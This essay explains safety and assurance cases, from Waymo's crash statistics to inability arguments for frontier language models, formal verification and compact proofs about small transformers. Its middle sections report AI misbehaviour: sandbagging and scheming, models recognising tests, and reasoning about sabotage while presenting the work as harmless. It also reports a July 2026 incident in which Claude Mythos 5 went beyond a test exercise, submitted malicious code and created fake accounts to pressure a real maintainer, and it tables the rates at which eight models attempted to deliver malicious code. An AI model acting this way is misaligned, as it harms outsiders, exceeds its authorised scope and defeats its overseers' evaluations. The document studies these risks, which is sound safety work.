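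There is much less data on rarer events and smaller areas. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes in the 8.6 million miles driven there, and would have a 15% chance of having none. The record is also far from what aviation requires. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 14 million hours. Even without a single failure, that would support a failure rate no lower than 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, over 200 times the limit for airliners. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much less evidence, because human crashes are frequent enough to measure.

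The total combines many software versions. The previous update, from Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March and also reported 82% fewer injury crashes. The fleet drove about 50 million more miles between the two updates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's view that safety "remained robust" although the operating environment had changed substantially, with airport trips and more complex areas. This is good evidence that Waymo's process for developing and releasing software has worked so far, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the next version's failure rate.

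Fleet data can reveal a bad update only after the cars have driven with it. The fleet drives 50 million miles in three months and, at the current rate, has about 34 injury crashes in that time, so a doubling would be obvious. Serious-injury crashes average only about 0.5 over the same period. If an update tripled that rate, the fleet would have one or two, which could easily happen by chance even without the update. A proof about a braking monitor, by contrast, remains valid when developers update the network, as long as the monitor, sensors and brakes stay the same.

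Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. If a driverless car entered a closed construction area and left without touching anything, the 82% figure would not change. The comparison covers only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, and its human benchmark excludes freeways.

Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are "safe enough". A claim that the cars stay out of closed construction areas would need its own evidence, such as trials at staged closures with varied signs, barriers and lighting. By the rule of three, 300 independent and representative trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 1%. A major software change would be a reason to repeat the trials.

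## Assurance cases for general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model has no single job that would allow the kind of comparison Waymo makes between its cars and human drivers. Within an hour it may write a cover letter, explain a blood test and run commands on a company's servers, and its developers learn about most of its uses afterwards, if at all. AMLAS, the York method for learned components, begins with a description of the environment where the component will operate, which nobody can write for a general-purpose model.

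Developers therefore argue that the model will not contribute to certain catastrophes, instead of arguing that it does its job correctly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case for a model that many people can use for anything. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. The case supports this claim by setting "capability red lines" for dangerous abilities and giving evidence that the model has crossed none of them. The list of dangers has to be complete, just as the warehouse cart's case had to assume that collisions and falling loads were the only hazards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the completeness of its list a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient."

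### From a threat to a test result

An inability argument is an argument that a model can't cause a specified harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists the statements such an argument needs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applies this kind of argument to hacking. Developers work out who might cause the harm and how, derive test tasks from those scenarios, and connect the results to the claim that the model can't cause the harm.

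Suppose a company wants to claim that its new model can't enable someone without hacking experience to take over a mid-sized firm's network. With invented details, the argument might look like this:

| Statement the argument needs | In the example |
|---|---|
| A red team has identified the strategies that could cause the harm | Security experts list stolen passwords, outdated software and tricked employees |
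| A model that fails the "proxy tasks" can't carry out those strategies | The task is to take over a simulated firm with 20 computers |
| The model fails the tasks even after training on them | After training on solved examples, it fails in all 100 attempts |
| The training brings out whatever ability the model has | Similar training improved other models' scores on related tasks |
| The model will stay unable while it is in use | The company will repeat the tests after every update |
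| The red team finds strategies about as well as users and the model would | The experts have broken into real firms for a living |

Only the third row is a test result, and it doesn't rule out occasional success. By the rule of three, 100 failures in 100 attempts show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but an attacker who runs it 1,000 times can expect ten successes.

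Testing the steps of an attack separately gives earlier warning. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) starts from a graph of how the necessary abilities depend on each other. If an attack has four steps and the model manages each one half of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 6% of attempts. If it manages each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack in 41% of attempts. A user who can do the hardest step unaided raises the success rate further, so the threat model has to specify what help the model will get.

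The same paper applies inability arguments to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Developers can argue that the model is unable to scheme, or that it could not cause unacceptable harm even if it did. The evidence is normally a set of capability tests, although the paper notes that understanding how the system works could in theory replace them.

### Abilities that tests miss

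A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, limits how much computing an AI agent can use in a standard test. AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An inability argument therefore has to assume a budget for the attacker. AISI also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If a model finds the answer by a shortcut, its score is weak evidence of whether it could carry out the attack.

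A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues require training on the task partly for this reason, since training rewards the model for doing it correctly. But if the training fails to bring out an ability, 10,000 failed attempts are no better evidence than 100 that the model lacks it.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. The developer of such a model can't honestly claim that it lacks this ability. The case then has to rest on safeguards or on evidence that the model won't attempt harm. AISI published an example safety case based on safeguards in 2025.

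### Arguing about what a model will do

Anthropic's recent cases depend partly on evidence of this second type. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed. In its first report under the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it expected to publish such a report every three to six months.

The August 2026 report makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The report bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination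 of the actual training, and the alignment tests.

Anthropic rates two of the supports as making hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely" and the other two as making it "unlikely", so no single support establishes "very unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one alone, but only if they don't share a weakness, as with the cart's camera and scanner. Experience with earlier models presumably comes in part from similar tests. If models can recognize those tests, both the tests and the experience provide weaker support. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

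Outside review helps check whether the written case reflects the evidence. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that such cases should borrow more from those older industries, and works through an example about deceptive models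 and weapons of mass destruction.

### The July 2026 incident

A security test at the UK AISI gave unusually direct evidence of how a model behaves when it believes, or tells itself, that its environment isn't real. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst run, it unsuccessfully attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

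Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run at AISI with simulated websites. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A safety case should therefore not treat a model's answers about right and wrong as evidence of how it will act during a long task.

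The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
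| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros support different claims. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, so its zero is evidence of inability and may not hold for a more capable successor. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task, which would be much better evidence if it behaved the same way outside tests.

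Newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. By the rule of three, 100 runs without an attack support an attack rate below 3%. But if the model recognized 90 of those runs as tests, and never attacks when it recognizes a test, only the other ten are informative, and they support only a rate below 26%. If it recognized all 100, the runs provide no evidence about real use.

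Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is not enough, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45%. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Written reasoning is still useful. In a separate test of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of the cases in which it continued, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

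More realistic tests are one remedy. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described test transcripts that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. By autumn, it had become harder to make tests this realistic. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of the 100-scenario runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays of the incident.

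The July incident is a good reason not to dismiss Astra's attacks, even though Astra correctly described its surroundings as fake. In that incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. It gave invalid reasons, such as that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants meant the maintainer must be an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight than bad behaviour when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

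### Guaranteed safe AI

All of this evidence comes from samples of behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a different basis in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof or other checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

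The proof about the cart's braking monitor already has this form. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance together with limits on the scanner's error, its specification is that the cart never hits a stationary object, and a few lines of algebra serve as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for far more capable systems in far more complicated surroundings. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

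Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its Safeguarded AI funding programme on this proposal, with Dalrymple as director. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", which ARIA describes as an AI system tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. A gatekeeper that checks each proposed action, as the shield did for a learned controller, doesn't need a proof about billions of weights. ARIA divided the work into a language and platform for world models and proof certificates, machine learning to help experts build them, and applications.

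In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to select a team for the machine-learning part, because its leaders expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon without ARIA's help, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025). It put more effort into the platform instead. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to demonstrate the economic value of frontier AI in business- and safety-critical fields. The next phase, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, shifts towards application and will probably begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA expects to fund a small number of further projects and reviews proposals every quarter.

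Those starting points make sense for formal methods because a processor's instruction set and a program's source code already have exact descriptions, so much of the world model is already available. Hospitals and rush-hour streets have no comparable description.

### Dickson's objection and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson centres his criticism on this difference. A proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it and inherits the model's errors, as the cart's braking proof did on a freshly mopped floor. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, software could hardly obtain models and data on starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees.

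In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives biology as the extreme case. He says that proving a biological product harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reply is that a world model can be wrong in detail and still be safe if all its errors are on the cautious side. Engineers designing brakes without knowing how slippery the floor will be can assume the slipperiest floor in the warehouse. This works well because that worst case can be measured. The approach is much less help with a chatbot's advice, because readers might use the advice in so many ways that a cautious world model would rule out nearly every answer.

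Supporters also argue that the past is a poor guide, because AI is reducing the effort that proofs require while attackers equipped with AI make weaker assurance more dangerous. This is persuasive for software, where that effort was a large part of the obstacle. It leaves Dickson's objection mostly intact for the physical world, because faster proving doesn't supply the physical measurements that a proof depends on.

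Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another co-author of the proposal, would apply proofs only to programs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The proof covers only the extracted code, so users get its guarantee only if they run that code instead of the network. Tegmark also wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans drugs that lack them.

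Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He argues that people would still want generally capable models and that developers who offered only verified tools could not compete.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

A proof about a network itself needs a way to cover the network's inputs. Gross and colleagues explored one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name the largest of several numbers. The main experiments used four numbers, each from 0 to 63, and a transformer with one layer and roughly 8,000 weights.

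Running such a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy, which was above 99.9% on average. This is a valid proof, but the method can't be extended to language models because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

A shorter proof uses the learned algorithm. These transformers attend most to the largest number in the input and copy it to the output. Suppose, for simplicity, that copying a number with full attention adds 10 to its score, and that the largest number always gets at least 80% of the attention. The largest number then gains at least 8 points, and no other number can gain more than 2. The answer is correct whatever the smaller numbers are, so one comparison replaces thousands of runs. When two numbers are close, such as 40 and 41, attention divides more evenly and the argument may fail. The proof counts inputs where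 the argument fails as errors, even if the model gets them right.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Each strategy is a program with a mathematical argument that its result never exceeds the true accuracy, so the compute needed for a proof is the compute needed to run the program on the model's weights. One strategy guaranteed an accuracy of around 95%, but its compute grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, or about 262,000 combinations. Strategies that needed less compute guaranteed around 80% or much less. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model's mechanism, and among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave better bounds.

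The main obstacle was noise. Real weights follow the learned algorithm only approximately, and a proof must allow for the case where all the small deviations push in the same harmful direction. A thousand random deviations of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. As these allowances pass from one matrix to the next, they can make the bound too loose to be useful.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 input pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound, so trying to turn an explanation into a proof was a demanding test of its completeness. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers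 that do modular addition, focusing on the nonlinear layers, which are harder to summarize than attention.

### What deployed models would require

A language model with 7 billion weights is more than 800,000 times as large as the transformers that find a maximum, but the harder problem may be that researchers would need to explain nearly everything the model computes, since any part they leave unexplained loosens the bound. Automated interpretability could explain more of the model, and developers could train models with a simpler internal structure, though this might make them less capable. Researchers could also treat the unexplained part as random noise instead of assuming the worst. The result would probably be much tighter, but it would be an estimate rather than a proof.

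The task also needs a formula, and "don't help anyone attack a hospital" doesn't have one, unlike "name the largest number." The accuracy bounds also weight every input equally, whereas an attacker will look for one that fails. An assurance case would need a bound for the worst input, or for inputs chosen to cause harm. The generalization bounds for language models don't provide this either, because they concern averages.

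Narrower properties look easier to prove. If researchers could isolate the part of a model that decides whether to follow an instruction hidden in a web page, they might prove such a property of that part for a restricted set of inputs. The safety case would still have to show that no other part of the model can produce the same behaviour, and currently that evidence would have to come from tests.
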